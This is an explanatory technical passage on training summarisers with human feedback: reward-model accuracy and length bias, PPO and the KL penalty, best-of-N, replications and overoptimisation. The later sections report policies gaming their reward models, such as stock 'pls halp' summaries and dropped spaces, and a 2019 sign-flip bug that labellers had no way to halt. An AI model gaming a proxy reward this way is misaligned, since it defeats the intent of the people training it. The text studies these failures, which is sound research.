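The 2020 project had about 65,000 comparisons, enough to measure how the amount of training data affects accuracy. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. They measured accuracy as the share of held-out comparisons in which the model gave the labeller's chosen summary the higher score. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the size of the model raised it by about 1.8.

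At those rates, going from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons (three doublings) adds a little over 3 points, and going from the smallest model to the largest (just over six doublings) adds about 11. Labellers had spent thousands of hours on the full set of comparisons, so using a larger model was often the easier way to improve the reward model.

Disagreement among labellers limits how accurately a reward model can predict their choices. On pairs of summaries from the smaller supervised baseline, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model agreed with a labeller 71% of the time, while two labellers agreed with each other 69% of the time. The model and the labellers each agreed with the researchers 78% of the time. But the majority vote of several labellers predicted another labeller's choice better than the reward model did, with 74% agreement.

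### Simpler predictors

Training a reward model requires expensive human labels, so it should predict preferences better than measures that need none. Stiennon and colleagues compared it with four such measures: word overlap with the reference summary (ROUGE), length, the amount of wording copied from the source, and log probability under a supervised baseline. For each measure, the higher-scoring summary in a pair was the predicted preference. Both summaries in a pair came from the same model, so a measure could not do well just by favouring the better model. The table gives agreement with a single labeller, where chance is 50%.

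| Predictor | Reddit, 1.3B supervised | Reddit, 6.7B supervised | Reddit, 6.7B human feedback | News, 6.7B supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another labeller | 68.6% | 70.8% | 60.4% | 66.9% |
| 6.7B reward model | 70.8% | 69.7% | 62.3% | 66.5% |
| 1.3B reward model | 65.8% | 67.5% | 57.4% | 64.8% |
| ROUGE | 57.7% | 56.9% | 49.9% | 55.2% |
| Length | 54.4% | 56.9% | 55.8% | 62.4% |
| Copying | 58.0% | 56.4% | 52.7% | 49.6% |
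| Log probability (6.7B baseline) | 61.9% | 54.3% | 47.3% | 47.6% |

(B stands for billions of parameters. The margin of error is about two points or less for the automatic measures, but up to six for agreement between labellers.)

ROUGE agreed with labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from the supervised baselines, but only 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from the policy trained with human feedback. This is probably because labellers already preferred most of this policy's summaries to the references, so similarity to the reference no longer indicated quality. The reward model's agreement with labellers also fell, to 62%, but labellers agreed less with each other too.

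Every extra token lowers a summary's log probability, so this measure was higher for the shorter summary about 70% of the time on Reddit posts, while labellers slightly preferred the longer one. Calculating log probability with a larger supervised baseline did not reliably help.

The news column tests whether the reward models had learned something general, since they had seen only Reddit posts in training. The larger one agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, almost the same as the 66.9% between two labellers. Stiennon and colleagues present this as evidence that their reward models generalise. However, always choosing the longer summary would have agreed with labellers 62.4% of the time, and the reward model itself gave the longer summary the higher score in 65% of pairs. It therefore beat a rule that ignores the article by only about four points. (The paper's main text gives 62.4% as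 the smaller reward model's figure on news, but its table gives 64.8%.)

### Edited summaries and artificial tests

Stiennon and colleagues changed summaries in known ways and compared the reward model's scores to learn which features it responds to, since agreement rates do not show this. The paper's main text and appendix report slightly different results for these tests, and the figures here come from the appendix.

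In the most realistic test, labellers made small edits to improve existing summaries, and other labellers compared the two versions without knowing which was edited. They preferred the edited version 85.6% of the time, and the larger reward model scored it higher 83.7% of the time.

Some of these edits changed a single word. One summary said that the writer did not like a girl he had a crush on. A labeller corrected this to say that he still liked her, and the score rose by 0.64, enough to move the predicted preference from 50% to 65%. In another case, a woman had smashed the writer's phone, but the summary said that he had lost a good friend. The labeller correctly changed "friend" to "phone", but the score fell by 0.64. The researchers printed seven such examples, picked at random from short edits that had moved the score by more than 0.5, and the score moved in the right direction in six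 of them.

The reward model is biased against edits that shorten a summary. It favoured them only 66.0% of the time, against 76.2% for people. When an edit made the summary longer, the reward model favoured it about as often as people did, 89.2% against 88.6%. About three quarters of the edits added length, so the overall average looks better than it would with an even mix of longer and shorter edits.

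The researchers also built artificial pairs in which one summary was clearly meant to be better.

| Intended better summary | Intended worse summary | 1.3B reward model correct | 6.7B reward model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original summary | Same summary with people's roles reversed | 93.1% | 97.4% |
| Post's title | Title of a random post | 97.4% | 98.5% |
| First three sentences in order | Same sentences shuffled | 68.1% | 75.5% |
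| Post's title | Same title repeated twice | 84.6% | 58.4% |
| Reference summary | Reference with "What should I do?" added | 34.3% | 74.5% |

ROUGE would barely register the reversed roles in the first row, but both reward models almost always did.

The last two rows show failures. The "What should I do?" test used posts from a part of Reddit where people tell embarrassing stories rather than ask for advice, so the added question was wrong. The smaller model still scored the summary higher with the question in about two thirds of cases. Many posts in the training data ask for advice, so good summaries probably ended with a question often enough for the model to learn to reward one anywhere. The larger model mostly avoided this mistake, but it did much worse on the repeated title, scoring the summary higher with the pointless repetition in about 42% of cases. Making the reward model larger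 raised its average accuracy but did not remove every flaw, and a policy trained on its scores can learn to exploit those that remain.

### Length as a shortcut

The limit on summary length kept the bias towards longer text fairly small on Reddit, where length explained only a minority of the trained policies' gains. The bias can dominate in tasks that allow longer answers. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studied answers to general questions, answers to technical questions, and dialogue. The reward models turned a slight preference for longer answers in the data into a strong one. People preferred the longer answer in only 56%, 60% and 63% of pairs respectively, but across eight answers to the same question, the correlation between length and the reward model's score was 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67.

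To see how this happened, the researchers tracked the gap between the two answers' scores on each training pair as the reward model learned. On most pairs the gap stayed close to zero, so the model had learned little from them. The gap grew large mostly on pairs where people had preferred the longer answer. When the model scored the rejected answer much higher, that answer was usually the longer one. Length is easy to detect and helps a little on many pairs, so a model that can't learn why people preferred an answer relies on length instead.

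Singhal and colleagues then measured how this affected the policies. They sorted answers into groups of similar length and compared scores within each group before and after reinforcement learning. Holding length constant left only 2% of the gain in reward for general questions, 27% for dialogue, and 53% for technical questions, where the answers were already close to the maximum length before training.

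They also replaced the reward model with a formula that used only length:

reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

This reward is highest when an answer is exactly as long as the target, regardless of its content. Policies trained on it beat the supervised model in 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons. Policies trained on the learned reward models did so in 58%, 58% and 63%.

OpenAI language models imitating human annotators judged these comparisons, and they may have favoured length too, but that can't fully explain the results. Picking the longest of eight answers from the supervised model won only 48%, 57% and 52% of the time, even though the answers to general questions and in dialogue were longer than those from the policies trained on length. Training on length must have changed the answers in other ways, and Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for straying from the supervised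 model pushed the policy towards more descriptive text instead of repetition.

The length bias was hard to remove. When the researchers balanced the data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often, the reward model for general questions lost its correlation with length, but its accuracy also fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. In dialogue, balancing hardly changed the correlation. The researchers had more success when they added pairs in which a good answer to a different question was labeled as the worse one. This halved the correlation on general questions, to 0.35, and raised accuracy by a point. To rank these pairs correctly, the model has to learn whether an answer fits the question, which can't be judged from length.

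Since then developers have cleaned their data to reduce the preference for long answers, and some have overcorrected. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each model compared a wrong answer with a correct one, first in a concise version of about 170 words and then in a wordy version of about 480. An older model favoured the wordy answers, but several of the newest penalised them, so they more often ranked a wrong answer above a correct one when the correct one was long.

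All five models also gave lower scores to answers that expressed doubt. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. Fein and colleagues reduced both biases without retraining. They found the direction in the network's internal values that separated wordy from concise answers, or hesitant from direct ones, and subtracted it before the model calculated its score. This did not work for the models' tendency to favour answers that agreed with the user, because the same internal signal also helped them recognise correct answers.

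Correcting one bias can also strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that a penalty on length alone may push a policy towards other features that reward models overvalue, most likely flattery and a confident tone. Some biases come from the language model on which a reward model is built, rather than from the comparisons. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on Meta's Llama differed systematically from those built on Google's Gemma in the values they favoured, even when the preference data were the same.

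### Accuracy and the quality of the trained policy

Recent work finds a weak link between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy it trains. Researchers usually choose between reward models by their accuracy, assuming that a more accurate one will train a better policy.

One reason is that accuracy depends only on which summary scores higher, whereas reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. The policy learns by making outputs more likely when they score above its average. A reward model could give gibberish very low scores and rank all sensible summaries correctly, but with almost equal scores. Its accuracy would be perfect, yet a policy that already writes sensible summaries would get almost no signal about which to write more often.

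Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that training is slow when the policy's likely outputs get similar scores, however accurate the reward model is. The minimum time to reach a given improvement grows as the inverse cube root of the variance, or spread, of those scores, so a variance a thousand times smaller makes the minimum ten times longer. The spread depends on what the policy tends to write, so a reward model that trains one policy well can train another poorly. In their experiments, a learned reward model sometimes trained a policy better than the true reward did, because it spread the scores further apart.

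Errors can also differ in how much they matter. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the best output deserves a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. If the policy is initially much more likely to write the mediocre output, training on these correct rewards makes it stall there for a long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre output −1, the policy moves straight towards the best one. Errors about outputs that the policy almost never writes have hardly any effect.

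Shang and colleagues then trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the improvement in the policy stayed below 0.4, and in some settings it was negative. Ignoring errors that are harmless according to their theory usually made accuracy a better predictor of improvement, but the correlation was still below 0.4. They measured improvement with another reward model rather than human judgement, and saw similar trends when a GPT model compared the outputs.

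Two other studies suggest that accuracy can identify a bad reward model but is a poor guide for choosing among decent ones. *R-Align* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.37 between accuracy on one benchmark and the quality of the trained policies, but the reward models it compared all scored between about 73% and 76%, so accuracy varied too little to explain much. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduces a widely used test of reward models, covers a wider range. Policies trained with low-scoring reward models were worse, but those trained with reward models scoring from about 50% up to the maximum of 68.5% were all similarly good.

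*RewardBench 2* also reports that even top-scoring reward models often failed to improve a policy that started from a different model than they did, and that results dropped when the reward model and the policy were trained on different kinds of prompts. Stiennon and colleagues avoided both problems in 2020 by starting their reward model and policy from the same supervised baseline and training both on Reddit posts.

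## Training the summariser to score well

The policy writes a summary one token at a time, but the reward model scores only whole summaries. If a 40-token summary scores badly, the score alone is not enough to identify which of the 40 choices caused it. Imitation avoids this problem because the reference summary gives a correct answer for every token. Stiennon and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning, which can improve a policy using only a final score.

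### How PPO learns from a single score

In reinforcement learning, an episode is one complete attempt at a task, which here means writing one summary. The policy reads a post, picks a token at random according to its own probabilities, adds it to the text and picks the next, until it produces a special token that marks the end. The reward model gives a score only after the summary is complete.

The researchers trained the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that OpenAI published in 2017. It repeats this cycle:

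1. The policy writes a batch of summaries of different posts, and the reward model scores them. A batch was 512 summaries for the policy with 1.3 billion parameters and 256 for the one with 6.7 billion.
2. A second network, the value network, estimates at each token what final reward the summary is heading for.
3. The algorithm compares what happened after each token with what the value network had expected. The difference is the token's advantage.
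4. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely in similar contexts, and tokens with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the value network estimates that a summary of the beach-date post will score 0.2. The policy then writes "first ever date", and the estimate rises to 0.9. If the summary does score well, those words get most of the credit, and an unnecessary "Thanks!" at the end gets little.

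The word "proximal" refers to keeping each update small. The policy trains on each batch four times, but the batch contains only what the policy wrote before the first update. If the policy changes too much, the batch no longer reflects what it would write. PPO therefore compares each token's probability under the updated policy with its probability when the policy wrote the batch. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) uses a setting that stops rewarding the policy for making a good token more likely once its probability has risen by 20%, or a bad token less likely once its probability has fallen by 20%.

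A full run in 2020 took one million episodes. Reinforcement learning needs posts but no reference summaries, so Stiennon and colleagues could also use posts whose summaries they had rejected as too short or too long. This raised the number of available posts from 123,169 to 287,790.

In 2019, the policy and the value network had been a single network with two outputs. Stiennon and colleagues separated them because early corrections to the value estimates could damage the policy's ability to write. In a direct test, separate networks reached a higher reward. Separating them also let the researchers start the value network as a copy of the reward model, which was already trained to score summaries. The disadvantage is that training uses more memory, because it now involves four large networks: the policy, the value network, the reward model and the supervised baseline, which the penalty described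 below requires.

Ziegler and colleagues had also tried to combine the policy and the reward model in one network, hoping that the reward model would then keep up with the policy and be harder to exploit, but they could not make it work. They had at most 60,000 human labels but two million episodes, so the network had to train on the same labels many times to stay good at both tasks, and it overfitted to the labels.

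Unfinished summaries need a special rule, because a reward model learns to score only complete ones. Ziegler and colleagues gave a fixed score of −1 to any summary without a suitable stopping point. Huang and colleagues suspect that the 2020 project did something similar, since its policy always finished within the 48-token limit.

### The penalty for moving away from the baseline

The policy does not train on the reward model's score alone. Its full reward for writing summary y of post x is:

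R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)]

Here r is the reward model's score, π(y|x) and π_SFT(y|x) are the probabilities that the policy and the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) baseline give to the summary, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If both models give the summary the same probability, the logarithm is zero and there is no penalty. The penalty grows as the policy's probability rises relative to the baseline's.

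The logarithm, averaged over the policy's own summaries, is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the baseline. For the final 6.7-billion-parameter policy, β was 0.05 and the KL divergence was 14 nats, so the penalty averaged 0.05 × 14 = 0.7 reward units, and the move was worthwhile only if it raised the average score by more than 0.7. If the scores of two summaries of the same post differ by 0.7, the reward model predicts that labellers will prefer the higher-scoring one 67% of the time.

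A divergence of 14 nats means that a typical summary from the policy was about 1.2 million times (e¹⁴) as likely under the policy as under the baseline. The ratio is this large because it compounds over the whole summary. Over 45 tokens, the divergence is 0.31 nats per token, which makes each token about 1.4 times as likely on average.

The logarithm for a whole summary is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens, so the training program can apply the penalty token by token. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the last token receives the reward model's score of 4.50, and every other token receives only its share of the penalty.

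Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty for two reasons. They want to keep the policy's summaries close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, since its scores for very different text may be meaningless. They also want the policy to keep trying different summaries. A policy that always wrote the same summary of a post would give it a probability of 1. If the baseline gave that summary a probability of one in a million, the penalty would be 0.05 × 13.8, or 0.69.

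Ziegler and colleagues tested what happens without a penalty for moving away from the original model. They trained a model to continue passages from novels and rewarded it when a classifier trained on product reviews rated the text as positive. It produced strings such as "easily easily easily!" The text was still nonsense when they replaced the penalty with a reward for varied output, so the penalty worked by keeping the model close to one that already wrote normal English.

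The right value of β is hard to know in advance. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β could end at very different distances from the starting model. In some experiments they therefore chose a target distance, such as 10 nats, and had the program raise β by up to 2% per update when the policy was too far away and lower it when the policy was too close. In 2020 the researchers kept β fixed during each run. Three of their 1.3-billion-parameter policies had the same starting point and the same reward model, an earlier version of the final one:

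| β | KL divergence at the end (nats) | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.8 | 0.38 |
| 0.07 | 9.4 | 0.66 |
| 0.05 | 19.0 | 0.95 |

Halving β let the policy move five times as far. If a policy moves far enough, its summaries get worse even though their scores keep rising.

### The best policy for a given reward model

Some algebra shows which policy would earn the highest possible reward. It is:

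π*(y|x) = π_SFT(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best policy multiplies each summary's baseline probability by a factor that grows with the summary's score. Dividing by Z(x) makes the resulting probabilities add up to 1.

To see why, rearrange this formula to give r(x, y) = β log Z(x) + β log[π*(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)]. Putting this into the full reward cancels the baseline's probabilities:

R(x, y) = β log Z(x) − β log[π(y|x) / π*(y|x)]

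Averaged over the policy's summaries, the last term is β times the KL divergence between π and π*. This divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical. The first term is the same for every policy, so no policy can score higher than π*.

The result of the formula also depends strongly on β. Suppose the baseline writes two summaries equally often, and the reward model scores one 0.5 higher, which corresponds to a prediction that labellers will prefer it 62% of the time. With β = 1, the best policy would write that summary 1.6 times as often as the other, matching the predicted odds. With β = 0.05, it would write it e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as often. A small β can therefore turn a mild preference into near certainty, even when that preference comes from a small error in the reward model.

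In practice, nobody can compute this policy exactly, because calculating Z(x) would mean scoring every possible summary. Ziegler and colleagues estimated its reward on the sentiment task by drawing many continuations from the starting model and weighting them by the exponential factor. After two million episodes, PPO's reward was still well below this estimate, although longer training closed most of the gap. Trained policies are therefore likely to be less extreme than the one the formula gives.

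### Choosing the best of N

Best-of-N sampling is a much simpler way to use a reward model and needs no further training. The supervised baseline generates N summaries of a post, the reward model scores them, and the program keeps the one with the highest score. Stiennon and colleagues used this method alongside PPO, with N between 8 and 512 for the summaries they sent to labellers to collect training data.

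Choosing the best of N changes which summaries come out, so it also has a KL divergence from the baseline. Stiennon and colleagues calculated it with this formula:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

For N = 64 this gives 4.16 − 0.98, or 3.2 nats. For N = 512 it gives 5.2, so eight times as much work adds only 2 nats.

The formula follows from ranking summaries by score. Let u be the share of the baseline's summaries that score lower than a given one. Choosing the best of N makes that summary N × u^(N−1) times as likely as before. The KL divergence is the average of this factor's logarithm, log N + (N − 1) log u, over the chosen summaries. Over those summaries, log u averages −1/N, which gives the formula.

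This argument assumes that the samples are all different and have different scores. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that in general the formula gives only an upper bound on the divergence. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most make the better output certain, however many samples the model draws, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 3.2 nats for N = 64 and grows without limit as N increases.

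For summaries, the error is probably small. Beirami and colleagues show that it is at most 2N(N − 1) times the probability of the most likely output. If no summary of a post has a probability above one in a million, the formula for N = 64 is off by less than 0.01 nats. The error could be larger for a short post with one obvious summary, which the model might write several times in 64 attempts. In *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) extends the upper bound to cases where different outputs can have the same score. He also shows that the formula is exact when every output has its own score and the scores vary continuously. That result doesn't apply to a summariser with a length limit, because it has only finitely many possible outputs.

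Best-of-N gains a lot of reward for its KL divergence from the baseline. When Stiennon and colleagues compared best-of-N and PPO policies with the same average reward, labellers judged their summaries about equally good, but the PPO policies had diverged further from the baseline. Mroueh proves a limit that helps to explain this. If the baseline's scores for a post follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, no method can raise the average score by more than σ√(2 × KL). At 3.2 nats the limit is about 2.5σ. The best of 64 draws from a normal distribution averages about 2.3σ above the mean, so another method could do only slightly better at the same divergence.

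Once trained, the PPO policy takes less compute to use than best-of-64, because it writes one summary per post and needs no reward model, while best-of-64 writes and scores 64. PPO can also move much further from the baseline. By the formula, a best-of-N policy would need more than three million samples per post to reach 14 nats, though PPO improves less with each nat.

### The reversed sign

A bug at OpenAI in 2019 shows what the KL penalty does and doesn't protect. While reorganising the code, someone accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, and the error went unnoticed overnight. The model affected was learning to continue stories in a positive, happy style, not to summarise.

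The bug reversed the sign of the whole of R and also the sign of the penalty within it. The two reversals cancelled out for the penalty, so it still kept the model close to normal English while the model learned to earn the lowest possible scores from the reward model. Reversing R alone would normally produce gibberish, because the model would earn reward for moving away from ordinary language.

The instructions had told labellers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative. The model soon wrote only text of this kind, even when the opening passage was innocent. Ziegler and colleagues describe the result as "maximally bad output" rather than gibberish. Labellers could have recognised the problem immediately, but they had no way to stop the run. The researchers suggest giving them a way to do so, like the cord that any worker at a Toyota factory can pull to halt the production line.

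The penalty keeps a policy's text similar to the baseline's, but it does not make the reward more accurate. An automatic fluency check would catch gibberish, while someone has to read fluent text to notice that it was written for the wrong goal.

### Results on Reddit posts and news

In the main 2020 evaluation, labellers compared each model's summaries with the reference summaries. They preferred the summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained with human feedback 61% of the time, but those from a supervised model ten times larger only 43% of the time. Feedback therefore improved the summaries more than a tenfold increase in size did.

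The 6.7-billion-parameter policy did even better, at about 70%, or 65% at equal length. Length explained about a third of its advantage over the supervised baseline of the same size.

In a separate test, labellers scored single summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The policies trained with feedback did better than the supervised baselines on all four, most clearly on coverage. Labellers gave a perfect overall score to 45% of the larger policy's summaries, compared with 20% of the supervised baseline's and 23% of the references. Longer summaries can include more of a post, so length probably explains part of the improvement in coverage.

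Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with other models, and one of their examples shows the kind of change that training makes. In the post to be summarised, a 22-year-old man who has been with his girlfriend for five years has developed feelings for a friend. His girlfriend knows, they are spending a week apart, and he wants the feelings to go away. The supervised model's summary mentions only that he has feelings for a friend and can't get them out of his head. After PPO, the summary begins "Been with GF for 5 years", then covers the new feelings, his love for his girlfriend and his request for advice. A reward model scored the supervised model's summary −3.4, the PPO summary 2.9 and the man's own summary −1.7.

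A high win rate with labellers may show only that a model has learned their habits, not that its summaries are good. For this reason, Ziegler and colleagues had warned that it is "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same group of people whose judgements trained it. This had happened in 2019, when labellers favoured copied sentences. In 2020 the researchers had better evidence that the labellers shared their standards. On the comparisons used for the main result, labellers agreed with researchers 73% of the time, the same rate at which they agreed with each other.

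News articles were a harder test, because neither the policy nor the reward model had trained on any. Labellers rated the news summaries from 1 to 7:

| Model | Average length (characters) | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7B, no summary training | 142 | 4.60 |
| 6.7B, supervised on Reddit | 127 | 4.41 |
| 1.3B, human feedback on Reddit | 166 | 4.86 |
| 6.7B, human feedback on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |
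| 6.7B, supervised on CNN/DM | 300 | 5.40 |
| Reference summaries | 314 | 5.54 |
| T5, supervised on CNN/DM | 316 | 5.92 |

(T5 is a Google model with 11 billion parameters.)

Training the 6.7-billion-parameter model to imitate Reddit summaries made it slightly worse at summarising news than it had been without any summary training. Training on feedback about summaries of Reddit posts made it much better, and almost as good as a model of the same size trained to imitate news summaries. The policy had apparently learned something about summarising that applied beyond Reddit.

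Stiennon and colleagues suggest that the policy would have done even better on news if it had written longer summaries. Among the policy's own summaries, quality was 0.87 higher for every extra 100 characters. Extending this trend to the length of the references gives a score of about 6.5, higher than that of any system they tested, including lead-3. But the policy wrote few summaries near that length, so this estimate is unreliable. It is safer to conclude that the policy did well for the length it wrote.

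These results took a lot of computation as well as a lot of labellers' time. Reinforcement learning for the larger policy took about 320 GPU-days, equivalent to running one such processor for most of a year.

### Would better demonstrations have worked as well?

The policies' advantage over the supervised baselines may come from better data rather than from learning from comparisons. The baselines learned from summaries that Reddit users had written hastily at the end of their posts, whereas the policies learned from thousands of hours of careful work by trained labellers. If those labellers had spent the time writing good summaries for a model to imitate, the supervised model might have done just as well.

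Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged this gap. A fair test would have required spending as much labeller time on demonstrations, which are human-written examples for the model to imitate, and they could not afford it.

The same group at OpenAI ran such a test a year later, while training models to summarise whole novels by first summarising short passages (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*). The test used only passages from the openings of books and a model with 6 billion parameters. The same trained labellers wrote the demonstrations and made the comparisons.

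The researchers trained three supervised models, on about 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 demonstrations. They then took the two smaller ones and continued training each with reinforcement learning, using about as many comparisons as it had already had demonstrations. This let them compare policies that had used the same total number of labels:

| Total labels | Demonstrations only | Half demonstrations, half comparisons | Which was better |
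|---|---|---|---|
| About 10,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 + 5,000 | About equal |
| About 20,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 + 10,000 | The mixture |

Each additional demonstration helped less, so after a model had been trained on 10,000, comparisons were a better use of labellers' effort. Comparisons were also three times as fast to collect, so 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons took as long as about 13,300 demonstrations. This mixture gave better summaries than 20,000 demonstrations and took a third less time.

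This answers much of the objection. It also reduces the worry about labellers judging models trained on their own preferences, because the supervised models had now learned from the same labellers too. However, the experiment does not show that comparisons can replace demonstrations. Every policy trained on comparisons started from a model that had already learned from thousands of demonstrations, and at the smaller scale the two kinds of label were about equally useful. Wu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is more efficient once a model has passed a certain quality. But their calculation counts only human time, and reinforcement learning takes much more computing than imitation.

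### An open replication

OpenAI released its comparisons and its 1.3-billion-parameter models, but not the larger ones. Four years later, Huang and colleagues at Hugging Face, Mila and NetEase rebuilt the whole process with public code. They used OpenAI's posts and comparisons, and the openly available Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. To make the work easier to repeat, they used the same learning rate (the size of each training step) at every stage, and trained each model four times with different random seeds.

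Their results followed the same pattern as OpenAI's. Larger reward models were more accurate, and larger policies wrote better summaries. The best policy with 6.9 billion parameters beat the reference summaries nearly 80% of the time, and the two larger sizes both did better than OpenAI's released model. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, judged the summaries, so the 80% is not directly comparable with the 70% that human labellers gave OpenAI's policy. When the researchers compared summaries of similar length, PPO still beat the supervised models at every length. But win rates rose with length, either because longer summaries were better or because GPT-3.5 favoured them.

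The smallest models were less reliable. Two of the 1-billion-parameter policies ended about 50 and 85 nats from their baselines. They earned more reward than the other runs, even after the penalty, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the references less than 20% of the time. They had learned to leave out the spaces between words. Part of the problem was that the reward models of that size agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of comparisons, while the larger ones agreed on 73% and 77%.

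Huang and colleagues list more than 20 details that affect whether training works. For example, many programs use the same token to end a text and to fill unused space after it. Training usually ignores that token, so the model never learns to stop, and its summaries go on too long. Another detail is dropout, the common technique of randomly switching off parts of a network during training. It changes the probability of the same token from one calculation to the next, which disrupts both the KL penalty and PPO's limit on the size of updates. Such problems help to explain why others had found OpenAI's results hard to reproduce.

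They also checked how often the trained 1-billion-parameter models chose tokens that the original Pythia model would not have chosen. Most tokens were the same, and the differences were mainly at the beginning and end of a summary. The model apparently had much of its ability to summarise before any feedback, and training changed how it used that ability.

### TL;DR as a testbed

Researchers still test new training methods on the Reddit posts in TL;DR because the summaries are short and the baselines are well known. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) uses a typical set-up. The policy and reward model are 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia models that others had already trained on TL;DR, the summaries have at most 50 tokens, and GPT-4 compares them with the reference summaries.

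*Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow* (2026) compares the main methods on models of that size. GPT-4 preferred the supervised model's summaries to the reference summaries 48.5% of the time, PPO's 57.3% and best-of-N's 58.3%. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, reached 61.2%, and the paper's new method reached 68.1%. PPO now serves mainly as a baseline for new methods.

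Other work changes individual parts of the 2020 method. The KL penalty ignores similarity between tokens, so replacing a word with a synonym can be penalised as heavily as replacing it with something irrelevant. *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) tests a penalty that accounts for similarity in meaning. With a policy of 2 billion parameters, the new penalty raised the win rate over the supervised model from 84.8% to 92.4%. With 7 billion parameters, the win rate was 94.8% with the KL penalty, and the new penalty did not improve it.

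*GOPO* (2026) modifies GRPO, a successor to PPO that has no value network and compares several outputs for the same prompt. GOPO ranks those outputs by score and uses only the ranking. On TL;DR and a dialogue task, it reached GRPO's highest reward in about half as many training steps, and GPT-5 chose its outputs up to about 60% of the time.

Win rates from different papers are hard to compare because almost all of them now come from AI judges, which can disagree widely. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the best policy with 1 billion parameters had a win rate of 60.0% according to one judge, 78.5% according to another and 43.7% according to a third. But the two judges that assessed all five methods ranked them in the same order, so these win rates are more useful for ranking methods than for measuring how good their summaries are.

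The gap between two methods can also depend on the size of the model. In the same paper, with GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge, the new method scored 78.5% and a version of GRPO scored 28.6% when the model had 1 billion parameters. With 6.9 billion parameters, the scores were 89.0% and 87.3%, from a single run of each method.

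## What happens when the reward model is optimised too hard

A reward model only approximates labellers' preferences, so a policy can raise its score while its summaries get worse. To find out when this happens, Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against one reward model, an earlier 1.3-billion-parameter version of the final one. They varied β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the supervised baseline, and asked labellers to compare the policies' summaries with the reference summaries.

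### Quality rises, then falls

Policies that stayed fairly close to the baseline wrote better summaries than it did. As the penalty for moving away from the baseline got weaker, the reward model predicted further improvement, but labellers liked the summaries less, an effect researchers call overoptimisation. Eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preference.

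Stiennon and colleagues published sample summaries from a policy with a KL divergence of 250 nats from the baseline, compared with 14 nats for their final 6.7-billion-parameter policy. For a summary of the maximum 48 tokens, 250 nats means that each token is on average about 180 times as likely as under the baseline.

In one reference summary, a 28-year-old man from San Jose says he would like to learn gymnastics. The over-optimised version begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". It also includes a claim that his long-term fitness is being harmed, and ends with a vulgar demand for change and "pls".

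The other samples follow almost the same template, whether the post is about a broken fridge, a flatmate's rent or a lost job. Somebody "stubbornly" does something "despite" a reasonable compromise, and three question marks follow. This is "negatively effecting" one or two areas of life, and the summary ends with "pls halp" or something similar. Several samples mention an offer of compromise that is not in the matching reference summary.

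These stock phrases look like exaggerated versions of things that labellers reward. Naming the conflict, the excuse and the consequences covers a lot of a post in few words, and many posts end by asking for advice. The final reward model of the same size usually scored a summary higher when someone added "What should I do?", even where the question made no sense. The misspellings probably survived because labellers had hardly ever seen such text, so the reward model had no examples of them rejecting it. This explanation is a guess from the samples, but the repetition is clear evidence that the policy had found a formula that scored well on almost any post. The summaries still give the gist, so checking that they were on topic would not have caught the problem.

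Stiennon and colleagues ran a similar test on ROUGE, the word-overlap score. They drew up to 2,048 summaries of each post from the smaller supervised baseline, kept the one with the highest ROUGE score, and asked labellers to compare it with the reference summary. They did the same with three reward models. Quality peaked sooner and at a substantially lower level with ROUGE than with any of the reward models, even though ROUGE is calculated from the reference summary, which the reward models are not given.

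The baseline wrote all 2,048 candidate summaries, and choosing the best one moves the output distribution only 6.6 nats from the baseline. ROUGE's early peak therefore came from choosing ordinary summaries for the wrong quality, not from strange text like "pls halp".

### Unfamiliar text and false cues

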